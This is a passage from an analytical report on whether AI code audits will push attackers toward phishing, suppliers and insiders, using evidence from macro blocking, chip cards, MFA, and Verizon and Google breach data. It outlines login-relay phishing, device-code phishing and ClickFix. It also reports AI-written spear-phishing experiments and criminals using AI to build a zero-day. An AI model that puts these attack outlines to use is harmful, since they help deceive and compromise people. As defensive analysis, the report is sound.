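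Prices give some evidence about whether attackers moved away from software. Ellis argues that buyers want a result, such as access to someone's email, and compare an exploit with the cheapest substitute, including stolen credentials, compromised suppliers and recruited insiders. The Chinese contractor i-Soon, for example, charged $10,000 to $75,000 per compromised email account, whatever method it used. Nobody would offer millions for an exploit if substitutes were always good enough, and Ellis treats the Crowdfense offers as evidence that the richest buyers still want exploits.

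This is partly because a spyware company can reuse an exploit and spread its cost over many phones, like the mass attacker with a browser exploit, and its customers don't have to recruit a traitor near each target. A thief who wants only one lab's model weights may find a bribe or a phone call a better deal, even when exploits cost far less.

### How an AI audit differs from a mitigation

A mitigation makes many flaws harder to exploit, including undiscovered ones, whereas an AI audit removes individual flaws but can look for every kind. Weston regarded flaws as the attacker's cheapest asset. That was a good reason to prefer mitigations over hunting for flaws when experts had to do the hunting, but it is a weaker reason now that a model can do much of it.

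The main reason to expect an AI audit to push attackers harder than memory-safe languages did is that an audit isn't limited to one kind of flaw. Memory errors made up only about 35% of the zero-days in Google's 2025 count, so eliminating them would have left attackers nearly two-thirds of what they used. Charrier and colleagues say that missing checks on input and incomplete authorization were common in security and networking products. A memory-safe language prevents neither, but a model reading the code could catch many of these flaws.

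Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws, 70 of them memory errors. Rewriting the whole program in a memory-safe language would leave the other 30 for attackers to turn to. An audit that finds four-fifths of the flaws of every kind would leave 20, of which 14 are memory errors. Doing both would leave 6. When a program has fewer flaws of every kind, attackers have more reason to look beyond it. An audit also works on old code, which Google mostly leaves in place in Android, expecting it to improve with age.

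Early results fit this only in part. Microsoft (2026) said in May that AI models were finding more flaws in code it had already studied closely, but mostly in well-understood categories. Microsoft's monthly total rose from 130 flaws in May to 206 in June and 622 in July, according to CrowdStrike (2026). Increases like these will make the percentage of flaws exploited misleading again. If attackers had exploited five flaws in both June and July, that percentage would have fallen from 2.4% to 0.8%, even though the number exploited stayed the same.

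Unlike a mitigation, an audit protects only against the flaws it finds, and the next release may bring new ones. It will often miss design flaws, for the same reason that it misses loopholes. Android's guard pages would have stopped an attack on the Rust flaw even if Google had not found it, which is a good argument for keeping mitigations in audited code.

The larger obstacle is software that nobody audits or updates. Rapid7 points out that more than half of the 25 Microsoft zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025 let them raise their privileges on Windows machines, and that some of the flaws were older than the iPhone, which came out in 2007. Microsoft keeps old components so that old programs still work. An audit could find flaws in those components, but it can't help a customer who runs a version that Microsoft no longer fixes.

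Customers usually can't audit the code of closed products themselves. A lab that buys a firewall depends on the vendor to check the code. Based on Google's 2025 data, Ellis doubts that the gains from AI on phones and browsers will carry over to such devices. Attackers may be better placed than customers to audit the code. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign by Chinese espionage groups that targeted technology companies' intellectual property, potentially including source code, which they could search for new flaws in products that other organizations use.

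If a lab's audit shuts an attacker out of the lab's own code, the attacker may therefore turn to a vendor's code before turning to people. The lab can limit that risk without seeing the vendor's code. NCSC NZ, New Zealand's cyber security agency, advises organizations to list the systems reachable from the internet, decide which need to be, and put other controls around those that stay reachable.

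## What happened when macros, card fraud and password theft were made harder

Exploit mitigations arrived over many years, so attackers' responses to any one of them are hard to date. Microsoft and the card industry each made a common criminal method much harder at a known time, and security firms and banks measured what happened next. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, spread more gradually, but researchers have measured how many attacks it stops.

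These defenses made it harder for criminals to abuse things that worked as designed: Office macros, cards that anyone could copy, and passwords that anyone could reuse. None of the defenses removed a flaw from code, so these cases can't show what attackers do when code has no flaws left to exploit. They do show how fast criminals replace a favorite method and what they replace it with.

### Macros in Office files

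A macro is a small program inside a document. For years, criminals emailed Word and Excel files with malicious macros and persuaded recipients to click the button that let the macros run. In October 2021, Microsoft announced that it would switch off an old kind, Excel 4.0 macros, by default. In February 2022, it said it would also block the more common kind, VBA macros, in files from the internet. CyberScoop dates the full block to July 2022. Wixey notes in *Are threat actors turning to archives and disk images* that Microsoft also briefly reversed the block that month.

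*How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* (2022), by the email security firm Proofpoint, reports that the use of macro attachments in attacks the firm saw fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Campaigns with VBA macros fell from just under 70 to just over 21, according to Computer Weekly. Over the same months, campaigns that used container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%.

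Container files helped criminals get around Microsoft's block. Windows labels a downloaded file as coming from the internet, and Office looks for that label before it blocks a macro. If the download is a container, such as a disk image or a compressed archive, the label goes on the container and the document inside may not get one. The criminal can then talk the recipient into enabling the macro as before. Other criminals stopped using macros and put a shortcut in the container to start the malware directly.

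Most of the measured fall came before the VBA block was complete. Criminals may have reacted to the announcement, or the earlier change to Excel 4.0 macros may explain part of the fall. One busy group can also distort such counts. Use of Excel 4.0 macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware sent more email that month. The later figures are more convincing. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* (2023) reports that macro campaigns fell by nearly 66% in 2022 and had almost disappeared by early 2023.

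Proofpoint also tracked individual groups, which Google's yearly zero-day totals don't do. Of the 15 groups that used disk images in this period, more than half began using them after January 2022, and at least 10 groups began using shortcut files after February. In April, Emotet's operators began trying other kinds of attachment. These groups therefore took a few months at most to change methods.

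It was harder to predict where the attackers would go. Proofpoint had expected Excel add-ins to become a favorite replacement, but their use rose only slightly, and a year later there was still no standard method. Proofpoint describes some well-resourced groups developing and testing new methods, which others copied within weeks or months. The criminals had lost a routine that worked for years and had to keep experimenting. Defenders also had to write new detection rules and teach staff about new kinds of file, according to a defender quoted in Dark Reading's *How Cybercriminals Adapted to Microsoft Blocking Macros by Default*.

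Proofpoint's percentages don't show whether total harm fell. Suppose macro campaigns fell from 70 to 21 while container and shortcut campaigns rose by 175%. If container and shortcut campaigns started at 20, the total fell from 90 to 76, but if they started at 40, it rose from 110 to 131. A campaign may also be a hundred emails or a million, and Proofpoint did not count infected machines.

In the longer run, criminals largely stopped emailing malware. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) puts malware at 4–6% of malicious payloads in the second quarter of 2026, with the rest aimed at stealing credentials. The macro block probably contributed, but stolen passwords had also become more useful as companies moved their files and email to the cloud.

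### ClickFix

In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows a fake error message or CAPTCHA with instructions for fixing or passing it. The visitor follows them by copying a command into a system window and pressing Enter, which installs malware without an attachment that Office could block.

Microsoft (2025) says that criminals widely adopted ClickFix in the year to June 2025. SC Media, citing the same publication, reports that ClickFix accounted for 47% of initial access and phishing for 35%. But Microsoft's incident investigators attribute only 28% of breaches to phishing and social engineering combined, so the 47% can't refer to the same set of breaches. It is safer to conclude that ClickFix became very common than to rely on the exact share. Microsoft (2026) still lists it among the heavily used methods of initial access.

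Macro attacks and ClickFix both depend on deceiving a victim, so the move to ClickFix was not the forecast shift from technical attacks to human ones. ClickFix does require more of the victim, who must now do by hand what the macro used to do. Following several odd instructions is more work than clicking one button, and some people who would have enabled a macro presumably stop halfway. The gap of two to three years also makes it doubtful that the macro block was the main cause.

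### Chip cards

A magnetic stripe gives a shop the same data every time, so a thief who copies it can make a working duplicate. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, so a copy doesn't work when the shop reads the chip. British banks began introducing chip-and-PIN cards in 2003, and from February 2006 customers generally had to enter the PIN instead of signing.

The British payments industry's own figures, in millions of pounds, show what followed.

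| Losses on British cards | 2004 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit cards | 130 | 170 | 36 |
| Card not present (online, phone and mail order) | 151 | 328 | 221 |
| All card fraud | 505 | 610 | 341 |

Chip cards looked like a failure in 2008. Counterfeit fraud had risen because thieves copied the stripes of British cards and used the duplicates in countries where shops did not yet read chips. Fraud without the card had more than doubled. By 2011, however, counterfeit losses were 79% below their 2008 level and total losses were a third lower than in 2004. The use of chips in more countries contributed to this fall, but so did better fraud detection at the banks and extra password checks in online shops.

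Online shopping was also growing fast. Between 2000 and 2008, card-not-present fraud rose from £73 million to £328 million, or 4.5 times, while online spending rose from £3.5 billion to £41 billion, nearly 12 times. The fraud rate fell from about £2.10 to £0.80 per £100 spent online. This rate is crude, because the losses include phone and mail orders and the spending does not. But with online shopping growing so fast, thieves would probably have stolen more online even if the old cards had stayed in use.

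In October 2015, card networks in the United States made shops without chip readers liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards. This resembles the negligence rule in Varian's model. The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (2018) found that in-person card fraud fell from $3.68 billion in 2015 to $2.91 billion in 2016, while remote card fraud rose from $3.40 billion to $4.57 billion.

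The raw increase in remote fraud was 1.5 times the fall in shop fraud. But American online sales grew by about 15% that year, and remote fraud growing at the same rate would have reached $3.91 billion. The remaining increase of $0.66 billion is 86% of the fall in shop fraud, which suggests nearly complete displacement in the first year. That is an upper estimate if remote fraud was already growing faster than sales, for example because of large thefts of card numbers.

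Card fraud losses in Britain later climbed again, to about £671 million in 2018, with three-quarters coming from purchases made without the card present. But losses per £100 spent by card were about 8p, down from 12p in 2008. Thieves had mostly moved to online shops, which had less proof that the buyer held the card. They could get card numbers by tricking cardholders or by stealing them in bulk from a retailer.

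### What a second login step stops

Doerfler, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, studied more than 350,000 real attempts to hijack Google accounts by automated bots, mass phishers and people who went after chosen victims. Google published the rates at which login challenges blocked these attacks.

| Attack | Code by text message | Prompt on the user's phone | Security key |
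|---|---|---|---|
| Automated bots | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bulk phishing | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Targeted attacks | 76% | 90% | 100% |

A security key is a small device that works only with the website where its owner registered it, so a fake page gets nothing from it. Asking users for something they know was far weaker protection. Asking where they last logged in, for example, stopped as few as 10% of phishing attempts.

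The bottom row matters most to an AI lab. A phone prompt stops 90% of targeted attacks, but if an attacker targets ten employees and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 65%. With text messages, it is 94%. Security keys stopped every targeted attack, but that result is based on far fewer cases than the bot figures and covers only the login, so accounts with keys may still be vulnerable to takeover.

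Microsoft researchers Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) estimated in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* that MFA cut the risk of compromise by 99.2% overall, and by 98.6% when the password had already leaked. They compared business accounts with and without MFA rather than assigning it at random. Organizations that turn it on may also be more careful in other ways, so the true effect could be somewhat smaller.

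### Stolen sessions and login relays

After a successful login, a website gives the browser a session token, a piece of data that keeps the user logged in. Anyone who copies the token can use the account without the password or the second step. A login relay, which security professionals call adversary-in-the-middle phishing, gets hold of one like this:

1. The victim follows a link to the attacker's server, which passes along the real login page.
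2. The victim enters a password and a code, and the server forwards both to the real site.
3. The site accepts them and returns a session token.
4. The attacker's server keeps a copy and uses it to enter the account.

Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) describes a campaign in April 2026 that worked this way. A security key would have stopped the relay because it would not have worked at the attacker's web address, though it would not stop malware that copies tokens from the victim's computer after the login.

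Token theft and login relays are still a small share of identity attacks. From April to June 2025, password guesses made up more than 97% of the identity attacks that Microsoft detected, token theft by malware 2.4%, and login relays 0.24%. Guessing costs almost nothing, and many accounts still require only a password, so criminals have little reason to stop.

The most common attacks can do less damage than rarer ones. Suppose that 97,000 of 100,000 attacks are password guesses and 2,400 are token thefts. If one in 10,000 guesses and one in 100 thefts work, the guesses yield about 10 accounts and the thefts yield 24. Microsoft's breakdown does not include success rates, so the real ratio could be higher or lower.

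Relays once required technical skill, but criminals can now rent them. Tycoon2FA, a service that appeared in August 2023, rents out fake login pages and the servers behind them, according to Microsoft. It accounted for an average of 15.1 million phishing messages a month in the second half of 2025. Microsoft acted against its servers in March 2026, and by June the volume was down to 1.2 million. Microsoft reports this as a 92% decline, which measures the drop from the late-2025 average and so includes a sharp fall around the turn of the year. The monthly changes imply about 8.7 million messages in February, which makes the decline from February to June about 86%.

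No other service took over at a similar scale, and some related phishing by other services seems to have fallen. Microsoft counted nearly 12 million attacks in March that used phishing pages hidden behind a CAPTCHA, and 2.2 million in June. If Tycoon2FA's share of the sites was also its share of the attacks, everyone else's attacks of this kind fell from about 7.1 million to 1.9 million. This looks like a diffusion of benefits, but attackers could also have switched to other techniques, because phishing emails of all kinds fell only from 2.7 billion in April to 2.4 billion in June.

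A takedown is also closer to an arrest than to a lock, because it removed a supplier on whom many unskilled criminals depended.

Meanwhile, other methods grew, including device-code phishing. The attacker starts a login and gets the victim to enter the resulting code on Microsoft's real page, which approves the attacker's session. A security key doesn't prevent this if the victim uses it on the real page to approve the attacker's login. Security Point Break's *Phishing kits abuse Microsoft login codes to steal cloud access* (2026) reports a count by the vendor Push Security in which pages for this attack increased 37.5-fold over the year, though the count doesn't measure how many people fell victim. Tycoon2FA is one of the services that now offer the attack. Companies that don't need device codes can switch them off.

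Fraudulent calls over Microsoft Teams, often from someone posing as the help desk, reached nearly ten times their mid-2025 level by the end of June 2026. They had grown by roughly 80% since January, so they were already at more than five times the mid-2025 level when the year began. The March takedown can't explain that earlier growth, but the spread of MFA might.

Microsoft also says that stronger logins are pushing attackers toward workload identities, the accounts that programs use to reach cloud services. These accounts often have broad permissions and weak controls, and there is no employee to deceive. In the same report, however, Microsoft says that attackers' use of one major kind of workload identity to break into the cloud was stable or slightly down. Some attacks may have shifted without yet affecting the totals.

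### What the three cases have in common

| Defense | What fell | What grew | How soon | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro block | Macro campaigns, by about two-thirds | Containers and shortcuts, later ClickFix | Months, then two to three years | Unknown |
| Chip cards in Britain | Counterfeit losses, by 79% from 2008 to 2011 | Fraud abroad and without the card | Within about four years | Up by 2008, well below the 2004 level by 2011 |
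| MFA | Account takeovers, by about 99% where it was on | Login relays, token theft, device codes and calls | Over several years | Much lower for protected accounts, unknown overall |

Of the three defences, only multi-factor authentication (MFA) clearly pushed attackers toward people. Password-guessing bots don't need to deceive anyone, but relaying a victim's login or calling a help desk requires someone to cooperate. Criminals who used macros were already deceiving people, and card thieves moved from shops to websites. Attackers seem to move to whatever is still easy, which may be a person or another system.

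The new methods usually required more effort from the attacker. A caller can talk to only a few people an hour, and Microsoft says that a growing share of Teams calls go unanswered or end quickly. By contrast, a criminal can use stolen card numbers without printing a duplicate card or sending someone into a shop with it. Deception can also take little effort when it is automated. On June 1, 2026, one criminal reached more than 67,000 people in 42,000 organizations in under three hours, with emails that contained no malicious link or attachment, only a request for a reply. Microsoft does not say how many people fell for them.

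Nobody counted the criminals who gave up. The best evidence that some did is that Tycoon2FA's traffic fell 86% and no comparable successor appeared, although its customers may have moved to methods that Microsoft tracks less well. Bots that can only guess passwords also cannot get into an account that requires a second login step, no matter who runs them. When macros became harder to use, the less inventive groups survived by copying the others, so their lack of skill delayed them but did not drive them out.

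This evidence is mainly about criminals who will take any victim. Among incidents whose motive Microsoft could identify, only 4% were purely espionage. A criminal who can't get into one account can try a million others, which is why blocking 99% of attempts helps the average user so much. A state service that wants one lab's model weights will keep trying the same few people. Google found that codes sent by text message let through 24% of targeted attacks like these, compared with 4% of bulk phishing attempts.

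The counts also come largely from companies with something to sell. Proofpoint and Microsoft sell email protection and see mostly their own customers' email, so an attack that moves to a personal phone may disappear from their data. Microsoft and Google also evaluated defenses they provide. The card figures are better for judging total harm because they record money lost rather than attempts blocked. But they too come mainly from the industry, and they leave out scams in which criminals persuade people to transfer money themselves.

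## What breach and exploitation records of 2025 and 2026 show

The macro block, chip cards and second login steps all came before AI could audit code cheaply. If attackers have since begun to shift from code to people and suppliers, records of real breaches should show it, but the largest recent record suggests the opposite.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, using cases from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, insurers and forensics firms. Excluding employees' mistakes and misuse, 31% of the breaches began with an exploited flaw, up from 20% a year earlier. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), this was the first time in the report's 19-year history that stolen credentials were not the most common starting point.

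### What Verizon counted

Part of the change comes from new labels. Verizon now separates pretexting, in which the attacker deceives someone in a live exchange such as a help desk call, from phishing, in which the attacker sends a message and waits. Some pretexting cases would previously have counted as credential abuse.

| First known step | 2025 report | 2026 report | 2026 without the new category |
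|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaw | 20% | 31% | 31% |
| Phishing | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Credential abuse | 22% | 13% | 16% |
| Pretexting | Not tracked | 6% | Not tracked |

Relabeling therefore explains three of the nine percentage points by which credential abuse fell. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, adds phishing and credential abuse under the old categories and gets 32%, about the same share as exploited flaws. Orlando, who works for Push Security, which sells protection against these attacks, calls the picture "broadly stable". But the same two categories totaled 38% a year earlier, so their combined share fell.

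An attack method's share of breaches can fall while the number of breaches it causes rises, because shares add up to 100% and a surge in exploited flaws pushes down the others. Orlando notes that the number of breaches in the data nearly doubled. If it had exactly doubled, a drop in credential abuse's share from 22% to 16% would mean 45% more breaches that began that way.

The raw count is no better a guide. Verizon added contributors and collected more data in bulk from public extortion and espionage campaigns, so the count would have grown even if breaches had not increased. The bulk collection may also have overrepresented breaches involving exploited flaws, because a gang that uses one flaw against hundreds of companies leaves a long public list of victims.

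The four categories in the table also cover only 66% of the breaches. They exclude "baiting", the category that includes ClickFix. ClickFix made up only 2.7% of the attacks that Verizon's contributors detected in the browser, while CrowdStrike reported a 563% increase in ClickFix lures, according to Orlando. He suspects that many contributors saw the malware but not the web page that led to it. Both figures can be right, since a rare method can grow sixfold and still be rare, but an analyst with only one of them could conclude that people are a minor route for attackers or a rapidly growing one, depending on the figure.

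Classifying breaches only by their first step also leaves out much of what attackers do. Credential abuse began 13% of breaches but occurred at some point in 39%. An intruder who breaks in through a flaw in a firewall and then uses an administrator's password is counted under exploited flaws, even though the password may have enabled most of the damage.

The report's main limit is that its breaches took place between November 1, 2024 and October 31, 2025, before Mozilla's large audits began in early 2026, so it can't show how attackers responded to those audits. Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), says that the data predate the latest AI models. The report does provide a baseline, and a fairly encouraging one for people who want to audit code, because a defense can prevent more break-ins when it protects a route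 that attackers use heavily.

### Why exploited flaws rose before the audits

Slow patching is the most likely reason for the rise. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, organizations completely fixed only 26% of the listed flaws found in their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median organization had 16 listed flaws to fix, up from 11.

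Verizon also tracked individual cases, counting each flaw on each machine as one case. The number of cases in its data rose from 296 million in 2024 to 527 million in 2025. After 28 days, 35% of the 2025 cases were still open, compared with 27% the year before. Defenders fixed 64 million cases before the flaw reached CISA's list, 30% more than in 2024, but the total number of cases grew faster.

In every year of the data, organizations fixed only 30% to 40% of cases in the first week, whatever the volume. Verizon suspects this is close to a practical limit. If so, audits that produce many more patches will help a company only as fast as it can install them.

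Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026) breaks down the first steps in breaches by industry, and the differences might offer a test of displacement.

| Sector | Exploited flaw | Phishing | Credential abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 38% | 13% | 11% |
| Education | 34% | 22% | 8% |
| Finance and insurance | 22% | 20% | 15% |
| Health care | 20% | 14% | 11% |

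The low share of exploited flaws in breaches at banks is weak evidence that banks patch well and that attackers turn to deception as a result. The share is even lower in health care, and few people would say that hospitals patch well. Sectors also differ in what they must report by law.

### Suppliers, callers and stolen passwords

The share of breaches that involved a third party rose from 30% to 48%, but Verizon's definition covers much more than attacks on suppliers. It includes cases in which a supplier held the stolen data or had a connection that the intruder used, and cases in which the intruder exploited a flaw in a product the victim had bought. Most breaches through an exploited flaw are of that last kind, so the 11-point rise in breaches through exploited flaws could account for roughly half of the 18-point rise in third-party involvement.

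Some of the other cases do match the forecast. In the Salesloft Drift campaign, intruders compromised a company whose software connects to Salesforce, where businesses keep customer records. They stole access tokens, which let one service act for another, and used them to copy data from the Salesforce accounts of many of the company's customers. Those customers could have lost their records even if their own code had no flaws. Verizon traces many such incidents to missing multi-factor authentication, old credentials that nobody had replaced, or accounts with more access than they needed.

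Suppliers are slow to fix these weaknesses. In data from the suppliers' own cloud systems, half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions remained after almost eight months. But customers can react once attackers have shown them where the problem is. In a separate snapshot, 37% of organizations had an administrator account without a second login step on a cloud infrastructure service, compared with 14% on Snowflake, a data service whose customers had suffered a well-known series of thefts. Verizon takes the lower figure as a sign that customers learned from those thefts, much as the defender does in Böhme and Moore's model.

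Live deception also appeared in many prominent ransomware cases. Help Net Security links its popularity to groups such as Lapsus$ and ShinyHunters, which often phone their victims. Orlando describes another campaign that used device-code phishing to compromise more than 1,000 organizations through their Salesforce accounts. He can't tell which of Verizon's categories, if any, would cover it.

In the incidents Sophos (2026) investigated, attackers mainly got in through password guessing, phishing and other misuse of credentials, which patching can't fix. This is nearly the opposite of Verizon's headline finding, but a security company's clients are a particular group, so Sophos and Verizon could both be right about their own cases. Sophos says these methods became dominant over several years, so the trend can't be a response to the AI audits of 2026.

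These records show little sign that attackers are turning to insiders. People inside the victim organization played a part in 12% of the breaches in Verizon's data, down from 18%, and many of those cases were mistakes. But bribery and recruitment are easier to hide than a break-in, so the true number could be higher.

Attackers' use of AI doesn't clearly favor one route either. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 users it had acted against for malicious use of its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the initial access methods these users sought help with, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploitation of flaws. Yet phishing's share of actual breaches hardly changed, which Verizon takes as a hint that better-written lures don't fool many more employees. The sample includes only users caught by Anthropic, which rated fewer than 1% of them as high or critical risks.

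### Google's count to August 2026

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers flaws disclosed or exploited between January 2025 and August 2026, which includes part of the period after the big audits began. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports the study's main figures. Monthly disclosures more than doubled, from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws in those eight months, more than the 127 it recorded in all of 2025.

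Since the periods differ in length, monthly rates are easier to compare.

| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Rated high risk by Google | 2.3 | 9.4 |
| All other ratings | 8.3 | 8.3 |

The whole increase is in flaws that Google rates as high risk. The researchers quoted in *Google* (Greig, 2026) attribute the growth to attackers quickly turning such flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days". But if the analysts rate a flaw higher because attackers are using it, the table partly reflects how they rate flaws.

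Google suggests that most of the growth came from n-days, but its own counts indicate that zero-days made up about half of it, if both studies count in the same way. Subtracting the 90 zero-days that Charrier and colleagues counted for 2025 from the 127 exploited flaws leaves 37 n-days, or about 3 a month. In 2026, zero-days averaged 11 a month, which leaves nearly 7 n-days a month, more than double the 2025 rate.

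Attackers exploited 22 zero-days in August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the 2026 average would be between 9 and 10 a month, not far above the 2025 level. August could be the start of a steep rise or just an unusually bad month.

AI may be helping attackers exploit both n-days and zero-days. Google thinks attackers may be using models to compare the old and new versions of a program and work out which n-day a patch fixed. Google Cloud had already reported that the gap between disclosure and exploitation shrank from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes the first confirmed case of criminals developing a zero-day exploit with AI. The exploit bypassed the second login step in a popular open-source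 tool for managing systems. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own mistakes probably interfered.

Disclosing a flaw found by an AI audit can also lead attackers to exploit it before customers patch. Hacktron's AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access products that let a stranger run commands without logging in. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were within seven. The discovery helped customers who patched at once but put those who took a week at risk. Google calls such cases an early indicator, not an established trend.

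New software introduces new flaws even as people fix older ones. Help Net Security reports that Google tracked more than 1,500 flaws disclosed in 2026 in AI-related software, half of them in tools for coordinating AI agents. Flaws in the programs that run models could let an attacker extract the files that store those models. Attackers have exploited only a handful of the flaws Google tracked so far, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that Google had not yet seen a zero-day attack on AI infrastructure. A lab that hardens its older systems but quickly installs new AI software could end up with as much weak code as before.

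These records are consistent with Schneier's forecast, which assumes that code has already become hard to break. They suggest that most code has not. They are evidence against the stronger claim that attackers are already giving up on code because AI can audit it. But Google counts distinct flaws, not victims or break-ins, so its figures can't rule out that fraudulent calls rose even faster.

### A risky transition

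deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, offers a way to reconcile rising exploitation with the forecast. deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, expects developers to build AI auditing into their routine until code is harder to exploit than ever. Before that comes a "critical window of risk", in which attackers use similar models on software that nobody has hardened yet. He expects exploits to become cheap enough for mass campaigns and extortion, and he expects groups that used to save their exploits for special occasions to use them more freely.

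That last point seems to contradict Schneier, who expects attackers to hoard the flaws that survive. Both could be right at different times. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw that an attacker knows about. The flaw has a 54% chance of staying undiscovered for a year, so it makes sense to save it for an important target. If AI audits raise the monthly chance to 25%, the flaw has only a 3% chance of staying undiscovered that long, so the attacker does better to use it now. Once the easy flaws are gone, the few that AI models keep missing would be safe to hoard again.

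Auditing could therefore temporarily increase attacks through code, even if it reduces them in the long run. August's 22 zero-days would fit such an increase, but one month is far too little evidence. If auditing did cause one, an analyst comparing 2025 with 2026 would see attackers moving toward code and might wrongly conclude that audits had failed.

Installing every update immediately protects against n-days, but if an intruder has tampered with a supplier's release, the quickest customers receive the malicious version first. deSouza acknowledges this conflict between updating at once and staying with versions a company already trusts. A lab that patches faster because of AI audits could become more exposed to attacks through its suppliers, even if no attacker has changed plans.

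He doesn't say when the window will end, and his company sells products meant for it. But the general idea doesn't depend on his sales pitch. Models can find flaws much faster than customers install patches, as Verizon's data already suggested, and attackers can exploit the gap while it lasts.

### What displacement would look like

To detect whether attackers are moving from code to other routes, researchers would need to count successful attacks by route, before and after an audit, at organizations that use the audited software and at similar ones that don't. Suppose they had these invented figures for two groups of companies.

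| Group | Through code, before | Through code, after | Other routes, before | Other routes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audited | 50 | 20 | 50 | 64 |
| Not audited | 50 | 55 | 50 | 55 |

Break-ins through code and by other routes both rose by 10% in the companies without audits. At that rate, the audited companies would have had 55 of each. They had 35 fewer through code and 9 more by other routes, so about a quarter of the prevented break-ins reappeared. Their total was still 84 instead of 110.

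Other routes rose from 50% to 76% of the audited companies' break-ins, but only 9 of the 64 break-ins were displaced, so the shares alone would give a more alarming impression.

Verizon's and Google's figures don't allow this comparison because they don't separate victims that ran audited software from those that didn't. It would be hard to find out which victims did, because even the most successful audits may leave no public record. According to Help Net Security, public records have no standard label for flaws that AI discovered, and cloud providers often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting an entry in the public catalog.

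A simpler check could start with a product such as Firefox. If attackers exploit fewer flaws in its heavily audited versions than in comparable browsers, the audits have probably made it harder to attack through its code. To show that the same attackers then turned to users' passwords, researchers would still need to track particular groups, as Proofpoint did after Microsoft blocked macros.

### How attackers choose

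Attackers may take a long time to leave a route even after it becomes harder. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2017) starts from the fixed cost of making a new exploit. An attacker who wants many victims can put off that cost as long as enough machines remain open to the old exploit. The model predicts that such attackers will tend to use only one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are simple to exploit, and add new ones slowly. The security company Symantec's records of attacks against more than a million real computers supported these predictions.

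Suppose an old exploit still works on 100,000 machines, and a new one would cost $50,000 to develop and work on another 30,000. If each machine is worth $1 to the attacker, the new exploit loses $20,000, so the attacker sticks with the old one. If AI cuts the development cost to $10,000, the new exploit earns a $20,000 profit. Google reports a rise in n-days, which this model would predict when exploits become cheaper to make.

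Verizon's newer data also show attackers reluctant to change. Of 991 flaws on CISA's list with some activity in the previous year, attackers exploited nearly half almost constantly, on an average of 96% of days. Only a fifth of those constantly exploited flaws had entered the public catalog in 2024 or 2025, so victims had had about two years or more to patch most of them.

Work-averse attackers will respond to an audit only once so many customers have installed the resulting patches that the old exploit is no longer worth using. Patches for firewalls and factory software spread much more slowly than the macro block did, so any displacement they cause should also be slower, and a record that ends in August 2026 may end too early to show it.

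The study is about attackers who want many victims. For state services, one of the few public accounts by an insider is Rob Joyce's talk at the USENIX Enigma conference in January 2016, when he headed Tailored Access Operations, the hacking unit of the US National Security Agency. Joyce said that states rely on zero-days much less than people think. Against a large corporate network, he said, patience and close study usually get an intruder in, and there are easier, less risky and often more productive ways than using zero-days.

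Joyce gave no figures, and as head of a spy agency's hacking unit he had reasons to play down its stock of secret exploits. The talk is also ten years old. States do use zero-days, as the espionage cases in Google's yearly counts show. But his reasoning fits the cost models, since a zero-day is expensive and its owner may lose it by using it once.

If Joyce is right, many state attackers would not change their methods after a lab audits its code, because attacking code was never their first choice. An audit followed by prompt patching would still help, since known, unpatched flaws are among the easier ways in. It would not stop another of Joyce's examples, in which an intruder watches a network until the company opens it to a supplier for a weekend repair.

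## Controlled tests of deception and hardware attacks

Joyce said in 2016 that there were easier ways in than a zero-day, before AI could write a convincing email. Under the minimum-cost formula, an attacker switches from code to another route when code becomes more expensive to attack or the other route becomes cheaper, and AI could cause both at once. Breach records rarely show what an attempt costs or how often attempts fail. Experiments can measure both, and researchers have now run them on thousands of people and on the memory of current servers.

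### AI-written phishing

Spear phishing is phishing with a message written for a particular person. It used to take time because somebody had to research each victim. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, tested whether AI could do that work. They recruited 101 people through flyers and university mailing lists and divided them at random into four groups. One group got an ordinary phishing email and another got one written by human experts. For the other two, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote a message based on what it found. In one of these, a researcher could correct the tool's work.

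The ordinary email got 12% of its recipients to click the link. The click rate was 54% for both the experts' email and the fully automated ones, and 56% for automated emails that people had corrected. The tool cost about four cents per email, while the same research and writing took the researchers about 34 minutes per target by hand. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates, so its results still describe models from 2024.

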